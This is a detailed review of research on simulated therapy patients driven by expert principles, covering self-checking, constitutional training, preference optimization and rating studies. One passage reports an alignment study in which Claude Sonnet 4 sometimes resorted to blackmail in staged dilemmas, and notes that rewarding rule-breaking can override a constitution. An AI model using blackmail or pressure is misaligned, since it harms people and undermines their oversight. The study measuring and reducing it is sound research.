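In this example the applicability test did not catch the error. An answer of "N/A" keeps the check from enforcing a rule where it doesn't apply, but it does not trigger a rewrite, so a draft that wrongly applies the rule can still pass. The misplaced hesitation was corrected only because the model had added a question about whether the patient had answered. A more direct remedy would be to ask whether the reply avoids unexplained doubt when the therapist has offered no encouragement.

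The check also adds rules that no counselor wrote. The rewriting prompt requires the patient to show feelings indirectly instead of naming them, and forbids starting a reply with "Hi" once the conversation is under way. The rule about greetings is harmless. The rule about feelings fits the complaint that real patients don't announce their hopelessness, but 19 of the 25 counselors' patients had principles about showing emotions in detail, and some of these may call for the patient to name a feeling. A developer who adopts the check should treat its prompts as part of the constitution.

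Roleplay-doh rewrites a reply once and does not check the new version. In CARE-Bench, Wang and colleagues use the same two steps but keep revising until the reply meets every principle that applies. This is stricter, but if two principles conflict, the revisions could continue without improving the reply.

### What the check improved

For the main test, Louie and colleagues took 40 turns with one of the three errors from the logs of their user study. They generated new replies to each turn with five versions of the system. Three expert counselors saw the replies in random order and ranked them, with ties allowed, on consistency with the context, on adherence to the principles, and overall. They also marked each reply as awkward or not, and the majority vote determined the final label.

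| Version | What happens to GPT-4's draft | Awkward replies |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nothing | 15% |
| Naive check | One prompt compares it with the principles and rewrites it if necessary | 7.5% |
| Without rewritten questions | The full check, but with the principles in their original wording | 7.5% |
| Without added questions | The full check, but with questions from the counselor's principles only | 15% |
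| Full check | Both stages as described above | 2.5% |

With 40 turns, the full check reduced awkward replies from six to one. Without the added questions it didn't reduce them, which makes sense because the counselors' principles rarely cover ordinary conversational manners. The naive check, which only asked the model whether it had followed the rules, usually tied with no check.

The next table compares the full check with no check. It includes a second test on 50 turns that the researchers picked at random.

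| Criterion | 40 error turns: full check better / worse | 50 random turns: full check better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the context | 35% / 10% | 15% / 2% |
| Follows the principles | 35% / 5% | 14% / 4% |
| Better overall | 30% / 15% | 18% / 4% |

On the error turns, the check won 14 comparisons and lost 2 on following the principles. If the check made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The overall result, 12 wins and 6 losses, is much weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 24 percent of the time. More than half of the comparisons on each criterion were ties.

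Louie and colleagues attribute the weaker overall result to subjective judgment. One annotator ranked a reply third for following the principles but wrote that "it feels like the most realistic response in this scenario". However, the raters agreed more on the overall ranking than on following the principles, so the overall rankings do not seem especially arbitrary. For the full check on the error turns, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 for the overall ranking and 0.21 for following the principles, and the overall ranking also had the higher agreement for every other version. The counselors may have shared a sense of what sounded real that the written principles only partly captured, in which case following the principles more closely will not always produce a better patient.

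On 34 of the 50 random turns, all five versions gave the same reply because none of the checks had changed the draft. The researchers counted these as ties without showing them to the annotators. All the differences come from the other 16 turns, where the full check was better overall nine times and worse twice. None of the replies to the random turns was awkward. The check therefore leaves most replies unchanged in ordinary use, but the trainee has to wait for its two extra calls at every turn.

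The paper's abstract reports "30% improvements in response quality and principle following" from the check. The paper does not explain how this figure was calculated, but two results would fit. On the error turns, the full check had an overall win rate of 30 percent, and its wins exceeded its losses by 30 percentage points on following the principles. Both results come from rankings, which show which reply is better but not by how much, so they do not mean that replies became 30 percent better or that 30 percent more of them followed the principles. The researchers chose the error turns because something had gone wrong in them, so the random turns are a better guide to typical conversations. On the random turns, wins exceeded losses by 10 percentage points on following the principles and 14 points overall.

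The 25 counselors in the main study used the version of Roleplay-doh with the check, as did the CARE-Bench psychologists who compared patients with and without principles. Neither comparison can therefore separate the effect of the principles from that of the check.

### Self-critique with a general constitution

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, tested a similar method on assistants that followed general principles. Like Roleplay-doh, Reflect needs no training. The model first answers with the whole constitution in its prompt, then scores its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If the lowest score is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 3, the model writes a critique and a revised answer in a single step. Otherwise the first answer stands. In symbols, with sᵢ for the score on principle i and τ for the threshold, the model revises when

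min sᵢ < τ.

A single bad score is enough, so nine well-kept principles cannot make up for a tenth that the answer ignores.

The researchers wrote two constitutions full of requirements that the models were unlikely to have encountered in training, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. They ran 500 prompts with each constitution, and GPT-4.1, a stronger model than those tested, scored how well the answers followed the principles. The table shows how often answers violated a principle (a score of 1 or 2), averaged over the principles in each constitution.

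| Model | 12 principles: prompt only | 12 principles: Reflect | 10 principles: prompt only | 10 principles: Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Violations fell sharply for the two commercial models, even where the average score hardly changed. GPT-4.1 mini's violations fell by more than half, while its mean score on the twelve principles rose only from 4.55 to 4.65. A few bad failures can have little effect on an average, but one reply that is badly out of character may be what a trainee remembers from a practice session.

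These numbers measure conformity, not whether the answers got better. In one example, a parent is setting an allowance to reward a child for doing chores, and one of the principles is to include major events in American history. Mistral's first answer was sensible but had no history in it. The revision recommends teaching responsibility "as exemplified by the values demonstrated during the Great Depression", which follows the principle more closely but reads worse. Louie and colleagues' annotators similarly ranked some replies high for adherence but found them less realistic. Bell and colleagues also suspect that their judge favored answers that mention each principle explicitly. Such explicit mentions would be a serious fault in a simulated patient, since a hesitant person does not explain that she is hesitating.

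Reflect has no "N/A" answer either, so the model must score every principle, even one whose condition is absent. This matters little for rules that always apply, but a simulated patient's constitution consists mostly of conditional rules, and forced scores could trigger revisions that apply a rule where it doesn't belong. Bell and colleagues report that the self-evaluation already tends to find violations that the judge does not.

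With the twelve unusual principles, GPT-4.1 mini used five times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) under Reflect as with the prompt alone. With a constitution of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the model already followed almost perfectly, it used 3.7 times as many, and violations fell from 0.27 to 0.20 percent. The researchers also adapted an older self-correction method, Self-Refine, for comparison. In one round on the twelve principles, it used about twice as many tokens as Reflect but left about half as many violations (1.8 percent compared with 3.5).

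### Why explicit questions help

Bell and colleagues argue that models are better at recognizing a violation than at avoiding one, which would explain why a model can correct a reply that it wrote a moment earlier with the same principles in view. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, add that recognition depends heavily on having something specific to look for. They gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems, from law essays to mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes/no criteria, and asked the models to improve their own answers over several rounds. An answer passed only if it met every criterion.

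Revision barely helped when the models saw no criteria. The share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers that passed rose from 29.5 percent to 31.3 percent after four revisions. When the researchers showed it the checklist, without saying which items it had missed, 70.7 percent passed after one revision and 75.8 percent after four. Part of this gain came from seeing the grading criteria for the first time. A simulated patient already has its principles when it writes the draft, so a check should improve its answers less. But most of Gemini's improvement came in the first revision, which supports rewriting only once, as Roleplay-doh does.

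Lee and colleagues also tried telling the models about only half of the unmet criteria. The models fixed those and mostly failed to improve on the rest. Likewise, a fault in a patient's reply will probably remain if neither the counselor nor the model has written a question that covers it.

Revision without clear criteria can make answers worse. When DeepSeek-R1 revised its answers a second time without a checklist, 19.1 percent of its results changed from correct to incorrect, and only 8.1 percent changed from incorrect to correct. This is a reason to revise a draft only when the answer to a specific checklist question is "No".

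### How well newer models follow rules

Roleplay-doh used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models follow lists of rules much better, but they still do worse as the list grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as a word count, a fixed closing sentence, or words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table shows the percentage of essays that obeyed all their rules.

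| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Some decline is inevitable, because a longer list gives the model more chances to break a rule. Sonnet 5 followed all the rules 93.8 percent of the time when there were ten. If it followed each rule independently and equally well regardless of the list's length, it would follow all forty about 77 percent of the time (0.938⁴). It did so only 23.8 percent of the time, so it also followed individual rules less well as the list grew. Presenting the rules as a bulleted list rather than plain text made no consistent difference.

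*Instruction Capacity* (2026) found a limit of a similar size in an older model. GPT-4o mini had to replace particular words in a meaningless text, with one rule for each word. It could handle about 37 rules with 95 percent of the replacements correct, but only about half as many rules when every word needed replacing.

A typical simulated patient has about five principles, well below these limits. The longest constitution in CARE-Bench has 22, plus rules shared by all patients, which is around the number at which even strong models begin to miss instructions. The comparison is loose because only some of a patient's principles apply at any one turn, and because how hesitant a reply must be can't be defined exactly, unlike a word count, which a program can check.

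The content of the rules probably matters more than their number. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 recent models as coding agents and separately measured compliance with rules that oppose the models' default behavior. Every model followed these rules less well, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 85.9 percent of all rules but 78.6 percent of those that opposed its defaults. Most of a simulated patient's principles also oppose the default behavior of a helpful assistant. If the gap carries over from code to conversation, a good score on a general test of instruction following will overstate how well a model plays a patient.

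Conditional rules are harder to assess. *RuleWeaver* (2026) notes that most tests of instruction following check whether the output complies with a rule, so they provide little evidence of whether a model can tell which rules a situation calls for. *Test, then Route* (2026) studied the internal processing of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, as it followed rules of the form "if P, then A, otherwise B". The model evaluated the condition first and selected the answer in later layers. It answered correctly 96 percent of the time on one version of the task. So even a small model can follow a single conditional rule when the condition is clear and there are only two possible answers, but a principle such as "When the therapist shows empathy, open up gradually" is much less clear.

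*Beyond Similarity* (2026) separates the two judgments. A model decides whether each rule applies by looking only at its condition, so the action can't influence the decision. When in doubt, the model must answer no. Roleplay-doh asks about the condition and the behavior in the same question, with the draft in view. A simulated patient could use the stricter design by first selecting the principles that apply to the therapist's last message and putting only those into the prompt. That would address misapplied principles before the model writes a response, whereas Roleplay-doh corrects them afterwards. However, a cautious selector might drop principles whose conditions are vague, and many of the counselors' principles are vague.

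### Whether a separate check still pays

None of these studies ran Roleplay-doh's check on a 2026 model playing a patient, so the evidence for that case is indirect. Stronger models seem to gain less. In Reflect, the average score on the twelve principles rose by 0.51 points for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, but by only 0.07 for GPT-4.1, which started at 4.85 out of 5 and had little room to improve. Some current models also do part of the checking themselves before they answer. Eliav found that when Gemini 3.5 Flash received 40 or more rules as prose or in a table, it sometimes returned a fragment of what looked like its private check of the rules instead of the essay.

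Simulated patients still sometimes drift from their instructions. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of AI doctors, two senior physicians reviewed 32 conversations with simulated patients. Half of the patients were meant to be difficult, for example by being disoriented or giving vague histories. The physicians judged that the patient had kept to the assigned persona in 87.5 percent of the conversations.

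Which check is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a failure. *VeriSim* (2026) compares everything its simulated patient says with the patient's medical record, and regenerates a reply up to twice if it contains an invented fact. Contradictions of the record are easy to define and could mislead the doctor being tested. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trains an AI doctor on simulated consultations, checks each conversation after it ends and discards it if the patient broke character or revealed everything at once. This adds no delay during the conversation, but it can't correct the patient while a trainee is talking to it. PatientHub, a software framework for simulated patients, includes a version of Louie and colleagues' check called *RoleplayDoh*. This version tests only one randomly chosen principle per turn, so its cost and ratings do not measure those of the full check.

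On this evidence, a full check at every turn is hard to justify for a strong current model with about five clear principles. It is easier to justify for a small model, a long constitution, or principles that depend on subtle conditions. A developer can find out with little effort whether a check is needed by running the patient without one for about a hundred turns and having two people mark the failures independently, which would also supply the agreement figure that the pilot lacked. If most failures are long replies or repeated greetings, a few lines of ordinary code can catch them without another model call. If the patient keeps hesitating when nobody has praised her, the developer should first try rewording the condition, then add a question that tests for that error.

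## Training a model on principles

Principles in a prompt affect a model only while they remain there. Training changes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so the behavior can persist without the principles in the prompt. However, a training procedure can't directly use a sentence like "hesitate when encouraged". Developers first have to use the principles to produce either example replies for the model to imitate or a score for each of its replies.

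### Constitutional AI

Much of the later work builds on a method that Bai and colleagues published in 2022. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would comply with almost any request. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. When they instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against hacking.

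The two instructions together make up one principle. The researchers wrote 16 principles and picked one at random for each revision. For about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful behavior, they revised each answer four times. They then *fine-tuned* a model, meaning they continued its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example paired an original prompt with a revised answer and left out the criticism and the principle, so the model learned to give the better answer straight away. The researchers also mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model helpful.

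This supervised phase prepared the model for reinforcement learning, which needs scores rather than examples. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose between them according to a principle. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probability the judging model assigned to each option, so close judgments counted for less than clear ones. They combined these judgments about harm with human judgments about helpfulness and trained a *preference model* to predict them, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the fine-tuned model wrote answers, the preference model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

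Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, and it lost little helpfulness. The researchers could also change the rules faster, by editing the list and generating new judgments instead of collecting them from people. The number of principles did not clearly affect how harmless the revised answers were. Too much training, however, led the model to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. A simulated patient trained too long on a principle about hesitation might likewise start every reply with "I don't know".

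### What has followed

Claude's current constitution has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026). Anthropic now uses it at several stages of training. For this training, Claude itself produces documents that explain the constitution, conversations where it is relevant, replies that follow it, and rankings of possible replies.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which training data changed behavior most. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in staged dilemmas, for example by using blackmail. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Fine-tuning on versions in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 percent.

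Another dataset contained advice to users who faced dilemmas of their own. Claude drafted each reply, then reread it next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. A model trained on the rewritten replies misbehaved about 1 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when the researchers skipped the rewriting. Much of the effect therefore still comes from revising replies against a written text, the core of the 2022 method.

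These results suggest training on a counselor's reasons as well as the rules, since elicitation tools already collect both. But the evidence on reasons is mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that rewarding a model for breaking rules in later training could override its constitution, whether or not the constitution gave reasons.

Developers outside the large companies can train principles into small open models. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements for 11 characters, including a sarcastic assistant and a timid one that constantly apologizes. A large model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in view, and a small model answers the same prompts without it. The researchers then train the small model by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs pairs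 of replies but no separate preference model. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, DPO minimizes

−log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]),

where π is a reply's probability under the model in training, π₀ its probability under the model at the start, β a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The value falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely than it was at the start and the rejected reply less likely. Here the large model's replies are the preferred ones. In a further stage, the small model writes 12,000 texts in character, some about itself and some in conversation with itself, and trains on those too.

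This procedure doesn't require anyone to rate replies, so a developer could use it to train a small model on a counselor's existing constitution. The small model would also copy any mistakes the large model made in following the constitution.

### A reward that people can read and adjust

A preference model reduces a whole constitution to one score, which does not show how much each principle counted. The constitution itself often does not specify which principle takes priority, as Clifford and colleagues pointed out. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) give each behavior its own number.

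Claude Opus 4.7 broke Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) down into 329 items, each with a definition, a scale and grading notes. Each item had to describe a single behavior, with a higher score meaning more of it, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback are separate items. Some behaviors are hard to detect in a single reply. Praise for a poem may be sincere, for example, so the grader gets a new reply to the same request without the user's opinion and checks whether the verdict on the poem changes.

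The researchers used 89 of the items, mainly those whose scores varied enough in their tests. The model that they were about to train scored several candidate replies to each prompt on these items. Separately, it ranked the same candidates with the full constitution in view. The reward for a reply is

r = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₈₉s₈₉,

where each s is the score on one item and each β is a coefficient for how much that item counts. The researchers assumed that a reply's chance of ranking first is proportional to exp(r), and they found the coefficients that made the observed rankings most probable. They could then change a coefficient by hand, pick the candidate with the highest reward for each prompt, and fine-tune the model on the winners.

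For example, suppose a simulated patient had only two items: hesitating after praise, with a coefficient of 0.6, and answering the question, with a coefficient of 0.4. A reply that scores 2 for hesitating and 1 for answering gets a reward of 1.6, while one that scores 0 and 3 gets 1.2, so the first reply wins. If a counselor finds the patient too evasive and raises the coefficient for answering to 0.9, the rewards become 2.1 and 2.7, and the more direct reply wins.

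Gaebler and colleagues tested the method on three open models. When they raised the coefficient for conservative arguments and lowered the one for liberal arguments, all three models gave more conservative answers, even on seven political topics left out of training. The change had little effect on how harmful the answers were. A higher reward for helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful, so developers still have to balance the two.

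One of the models, Gemma, ranked replies using a constitution that discourages sycophancy, yet its rankings gave sycophancy a positive coefficient. After the researchers penalized sycophancy instead, the trained model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user liked it. In another test, they altered the preferences about job recommendations to favor gender stereotypes. Conventional reward models passed this bias on, but the itemized reward mostly did not, because none of its items could express the bias.

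The study covers assistants, and a simulated patient would need different items. The formula always favors more of any behavior with a positive coefficient, but a believable patient hesitates only up to a point. An expert would therefore need separate items for being too guarded and too open, like the pair for harsh and soft feedback. Grading also takes a lot of computing. The researchers collected about 2.35 million item scores for Gemma alone. A model may still change in ways that no item describes.

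### Whether detailed principles lead to better feedback

Most of these methods rely on a model to give good feedback when judging by a written text. Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, compared four such texts in simulated medical interviews, without changing any model's weights. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a patient, a doctor and a critic. After the interview, the critic gave the doctor up to 100 words of feedback. The doctor then repeated the interview with the feedback in its prompt, and the researchers kept the new version. They expected better feedback at this stage to improve training too, but did not test this.

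A group of 215 people recruited online compared pairs of interviews on six aspects of communication. In the baseline, the critic also gave feedback but had no guidelines. The table shows how the other three texts compared with the baseline.

| Text | What the critic received | Result compared with no guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Best Practices | Dozens of guidelines from a framework for patient-centered communication | Better at building a relationship, sharing decisions and responding to emotions; no clear difference in gathering or giving information; worse at helping the patient manage treatment |
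| Empathetic | Three guidelines on expressing, understanding and exploring feelings | Better only at responding to emotions |
| Doctor | The information that it was advising a doctor | No difference |

Detailed guidelines helped with the emotional side of the interview, but none of the texts beat the baseline on practical skills. Raters' overall favorites showed no clear pattern. Many raters disliked long or overly emotional replies, even when they found them empathetic.

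The result is less firm than the number of raters makes it look, because they judged only eight interviews, one for each text with each of two fictional patients. A single unusually good interview could therefore explain a text's success. The Best Practices text also has the same six headings as the raters' questions, which makes its three wins less impressive and its failure on practical skills more surprising. Redgate and colleagues suggest that models can imitate sympathy by adding sensitive phrases, whereas exchanging information well takes planning. The 50-word limit on each of the doctor's replies may also have contributed to that failure.

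### Training on expert judgments without a constitution

Experts can also shape a model without writing rules. In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) trained an open 8-billion-parameter model to play people with depression. They collected 3,042 conversations from public sources, including Reddit threads and transcripts of counseling videos, and used GPT-4o to extract a profile of each person, with details such as the severity of each symptom. Six experts checked a sample and accepted 85 percent of the details. Ten experts tried an early version of the model and suggested changes to the profile's format. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to produce the person's side of each conversation from the profile.

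Two rounds of DPO followed. The model already kept to its profiles well, so two replies to the same profile rarely differed enough to be useful for training. For the first round, the researchers altered 30 percent of a profile, for example by changing a severe symptom to a mild one, and used the reply to the altered profile as the rejected reply. This gave them 1,933 pairs. For the second round, ten experts chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn, and the researchers kept 250 of these choices.

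Fifteen counselors and advanced psychology students rated Eeyore higher than two prompted GPT-4o patients on all five scales, including natural language and fit with the profile, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. One of the prompted patients used Roleplay-doh's adherence check, but the paper does not mention experts writing principles for it, so the result does not show that training works better than expert principles. Liu and colleagues also performed no ablations, so it is unclear how much the 250 expert choices contributed.

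When a language model interviewed and rated the same three patients, it gave them nearly equal scores, and a judge that misses what experts notice is a poor source of reward. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to act as the therapist rather than the patient, checked its judge against clinicians. It used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, an established instrument that scores a therapist from 0 to 6 on each of 11 skills, such as setting an agenda. Two licensed practitioners rated 116 simulated sessions, and the best judge's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with theirs (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). That correlation is only moderate, but an early study of human raters put the scale's reliability at 0.59.

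The researchers dropped two skills on which the practitioners had agreed poorly and defined the reward for a session as

R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉)/6 − 0.1v,

where each s is the score for one skill and v is the number of safety failures out of four kinds, such as not addressing a crisis. A small model played the therapist in four sessions with each simulated patient, and training reinforced what it had done in the better ones. When the practitioners rated sessions without knowing which version they were reading, average skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rate of the four safety failures fell from 38 to 20 percent.

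Clinicians can read this formula and object, for example, that one extra point on a single skill adds 0.17 while ignoring a crisis subtracts only 0.1. Even with so small a penalty, the judge found an average failure rate of 13 percent, compared with 43 percent without it. To train a simulated patient this way, developers would need a scale of realism that experts apply at least as consistently.

### Choosing between a prompt and training

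Huang and colleagues also directly compared prompting with training. They applied four methods to the same small model, and their judge scored the results on all 11 skills.

| Method | What it changes | Average skill (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.203 |
| Fine-tuning on human therapists' replies | Weights | 0.140 |
| DPO on the judge's preferences | Weights | 0.308 |
| Prompt optimization | Prompt | 0.470 |
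| Reinforcement learning | Weights | 0.611 |

Prompt optimization, in which a program revises the prompt using the judge's feedback, achieved about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning and beat both of the other training methods. Imitating human therapists made the model worse. The same judge scored the results, so the comparison favors the methods that learned from it. Prompt optimization also may not have had the same amount of computing power as reinforcement learning.

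Apart from the expert's time, a prompt costs almost nothing to set up, but the model must process it, along with any adherence check, at every turn. Training costs more up front but less per turn. Reinforcement learning in TherapyGym took nearly 18,000 simulated sessions, and a commercial model judged each one. Afterwards, the small therapist model scored about as well as some larger models with an ordinary prompt. Training therefore makes financial sense mainly when many trainees will use the result, or when a small model can replace an expensive one.

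Prompts have a clear advantage while experts are still changing their minds, because an edit takes effect at once. To change a trained model, a developer has to prepare new data, fine-tune again and check that nothing else has changed. The method of Gaebler and colleagues shortens this process, because the item scores stay valid when someone changes a coefficient, but the developer still has to fine-tune again. Eeyore has no written rule to edit, so an expert who dislikes its behavior can only alter the profile or supply more choices.

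Privacy depends on where the model runs and what data it was trained on. With a commercial model, the scenario and everything the trainee types go to an outside company. A university can avoid this by running a small open model on its own computers, whether it prompts the model or trains it. Models trained on real counseling sessions may also reveal what clients said, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. A written principle need not contain anything a client said, but a counselor who bases a scenario on a remembered case should still remove identifying details.

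Training may help a simulated patient stay in character. Maiya and colleagues told their models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained ones kept their character best on average. A judge model rated the trained models' replies more coherent than the prompted models' in 89 percent of comparisons for Llama and 93 percent for Qwen, but only 57 percent for Gemma. The same model had written the preferred replies used in training, so its ratings may be biased toward its own style. These tests lasted at most two turns, and the sessions in TherapyGym had ten messages, so neither shows whether a trained patient would still be hesitant, or would have opened up by a suitable amount, after forty minutes with a trainee.

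The number of experts needed depends on how many patients a course requires. Roleplay-doh used one counselor for each patient. Eeyore needed six experts to check profiles, ten to improve their format and ten to choose replies, but the finished model can play any new profile. Prompting can also reach that scale, as the 500 patients in CARE-Bench show.

Eeyore also combines the two approaches. It was trained to talk like people with depression and gets the facts of each case from its prompt. A developer with a set of tested constitutions could do the same by training the model only on principles that suit every patient and have stopped changing, such as keeping replies short and not constantly saying thank you. A rule specific to one patient, such as that Katrina should play down her suicidal thoughts, would stay in the prompt, where an expert can still correct it.

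## Comparing principles with a scenario-only prompt

Counselors in two studies found simulated patients more realistic when the prompt contained expert principles as well as a scenario. Authenticity rose by 0.80 points on a 7-point scale when the counselors who wrote the principles rated their own patients, and by 0.31 and 0.40 points in two other sets of ratings. Some flaws in the studies could have inflated these gains, while a few probably made them look smaller. A third comparison, in PatientHub, uses a language model as the judge and does not test expert principles, although the name of its variant suggests that it does.

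### What the raters reported

In the main study of Roleplay-doh, each of 25 counselors wrote a scenario, chatted with an AI patient prompted with only that scenario, and rated it. The counselor then chatted with the same patient again while adding principles, and rated it again. Louie and colleagues later asked five of the 25 counselors to act as third-party raters. Each read unlabeled transcripts of both versions of all 25 patients in random order, which produced 125 comparisons.

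For CARE-Bench, Wang and colleagues picked 50 of their 500 profiles at random. This study was in Chinese, and Qwen2.5-Max played the patients instead of GPT-4. Two psychology professionals talked with the patients for at least ten turns each and rated them with and without principles.

In the table, the first number is the average rating of the scenario-only patient, and the number in brackets is the change with principles. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

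| Measure | Roleplay-doh: 25 authors | Roleplay-doh: 5 third-party raters | CARE-Bench: 2 professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 5.24 (+0.80) | 5.32 (+0.31) | 5.85 (+0.40) |
| Stayed in role | 6.32 (+0.08, n.s.) | 6.29 (+0.09, n.s.) | 6.31 (+0.23) |
| Resembled the remembered case (authors) or a typical case (others) | 4.80 (+0.76) | 4.91 (+0.49) | 5.60 (+0.36) |
| Mirrored the difficulties of the remembered case (authors) or challenged the counselor (others) | 4.52 (+1.00) | 2.13 (+0.22, n.s.) | 3.83 (+0.25) |
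| Ready for use in training | 5.16 (+0.64) | 5.05 (+0.39) | 5.69 (+0.23) |
| Would recommend to novices | 5.76 (+0.52) | 5.03 (+0.38) | 5.41 (+0.31) |

Four of the measures (authenticity, staying in role, readiness and recommendation) mean the same thing in all three columns. On these, the average gain was 0.51 points for the authors, 0.29 for the third-party raters and 0.29 in CARE-Bench. A gain of 0.29 is equivalent to about three ratings in ten rising by one point while the rest stay the same, so a trainee who met one patient of each kind could easily miss the difference.

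Scenario-only patients already scored about 6.3 out of 7 for staying in role, so principles had little room to improve that rating.

The weakest result concerns difficulty. Third-party raters gave scenario-only patients 2.13 for making it hard to provide support, and adding principles raised this only to 2.35. That is still near the bottom of the scale, although the researchers had asked every counselor to recreate someone who was hard to support. Ratings from the counselors who wrote the principles rose by 1.00, compared with 0.22 for the third-party raters, but these counselors were asked whether the conversation mirrored the challenges of the case they remembered. Because the questions differed, the gap is not evidence that the counselors were biased.

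One possible reason for the low score is that the third-party raters only read the conversations. A curt reply is easier to dismiss for a reader than for someone who has to answer it. CARE-Bench's raters talked to the patients themselves and gave higher scores for challenge (3.83 without principles and 4.08 with them), though the patients were also different.

The principles themselves may be another reason, since many of them made patients more cooperative. Fourteen of the 25 patients had principles about hesitancy or mistrust in seeking help, but 12 had principles about looking for solutions or showing insight. One of these was to "propose actionable steps for improvement". The person the counselor remembered may have done this, but it leaves a trainee with less to do. A constitution can therefore make a simulated patient more realistic without making it harder to help.

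### Why the authors' ratings rose more

The experts who wrote the principles had several reasons to favor the second patient. They knew which version contained their principles and had just spent half an hour improving it. The paper's first author was also available throughout the session to answer questions. The experts may have wanted the tool to work, or been reluctant to conclude that their own principles made no difference.

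The 10-minute scenario-only chat always came before the 30-minute chat with principles. By the second chat, the counselor had practised with the interface and knew how the model handled the case, which could have made the conversation go better regardless of the prompt. Fatigue could have had the opposite effect, since the whole session took 60 to 90 minutes. Separating these influences from the effect of the principles would require giving some counselors the reverse order.

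The authors' first ratings are more trustworthy than their second ones because they rated the scenario-only patient before writing any principles. These ratings closely match those of the third-party raters on authenticity (5.24 and 5.32), staying in role (6.32 and 6.29) and readiness (5.16 and 5.05), so the authors did not make the principles look good by underrating the first patient. The two groups differed once the principles were in place, when the authors' average for authenticity was 6.04 and the third-party raters' was 5.63.

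Either bias or the author's knowledge could explain that difference. Only the author had met the person the patient was meant to resemble, so only the author could notice that the patient had become more like that person. The 0.80 figure may fairly reflect whether principles helped counselors recreate the patient they had in mind. The third-party figure is more useful to a training program, because its trainees and teachers will never have met that person.

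### What the third-party raters saw

Using third-party raters solves some of these problems. They read the two transcripts in random order, so any tendency to prefer the second one would cancel out. The second session was longer, but counselors spent most of the extra time writing feedback and trying out rules, so the transcripts were similar in length. The scenario-only conversations averaged 13.0 utterances and the conversations with principles averaged 13.6.

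All five third-party raters had also been authors in the same study. Each compared all 25 pairs, so each apparently judged their own patient once. These 5 of the 125 comparisons could hardly have affected the result. If they showed the authors' average gain in authenticity of 0.80, leaving them out would lower the third-party gain from 0.31 to 0.29.

More importantly, the raters could probably often tell which version they were reading. Replies averaged 177 tokens in the scenario-only conversations and 120 in those with principles. They were shorter with principles for 21 of the 25 patients, and less than half as long for 10 of these. Raters who had built a patient with the same tool knew that counselors used it to cut long, fluent answers, so they could guess the version from length alone. Random order and hidden labels don't prevent this. The researchers do not report asking the raters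 to guess, so it is unclear how many recognized the version with principles or whether this influenced their scores.

The transcripts may also have differed in how the replies were selected. In the second session, counselors could rewind the conversation and replace replies they disliked. Louie and colleagues do not say whether the raters saw the discarded replies. If the raters did not, the transcripts with principles contained only replies a counselor had accepted, while the scenario-only transcripts contained GPT-4's first replies. The transcripts with principles could then be rated higher even if the principles were useless, because a counselor who keeps asking for another reply will eventually get a better one. Trainees would not benefit from this selection, because nobody reviews the replies during practice.

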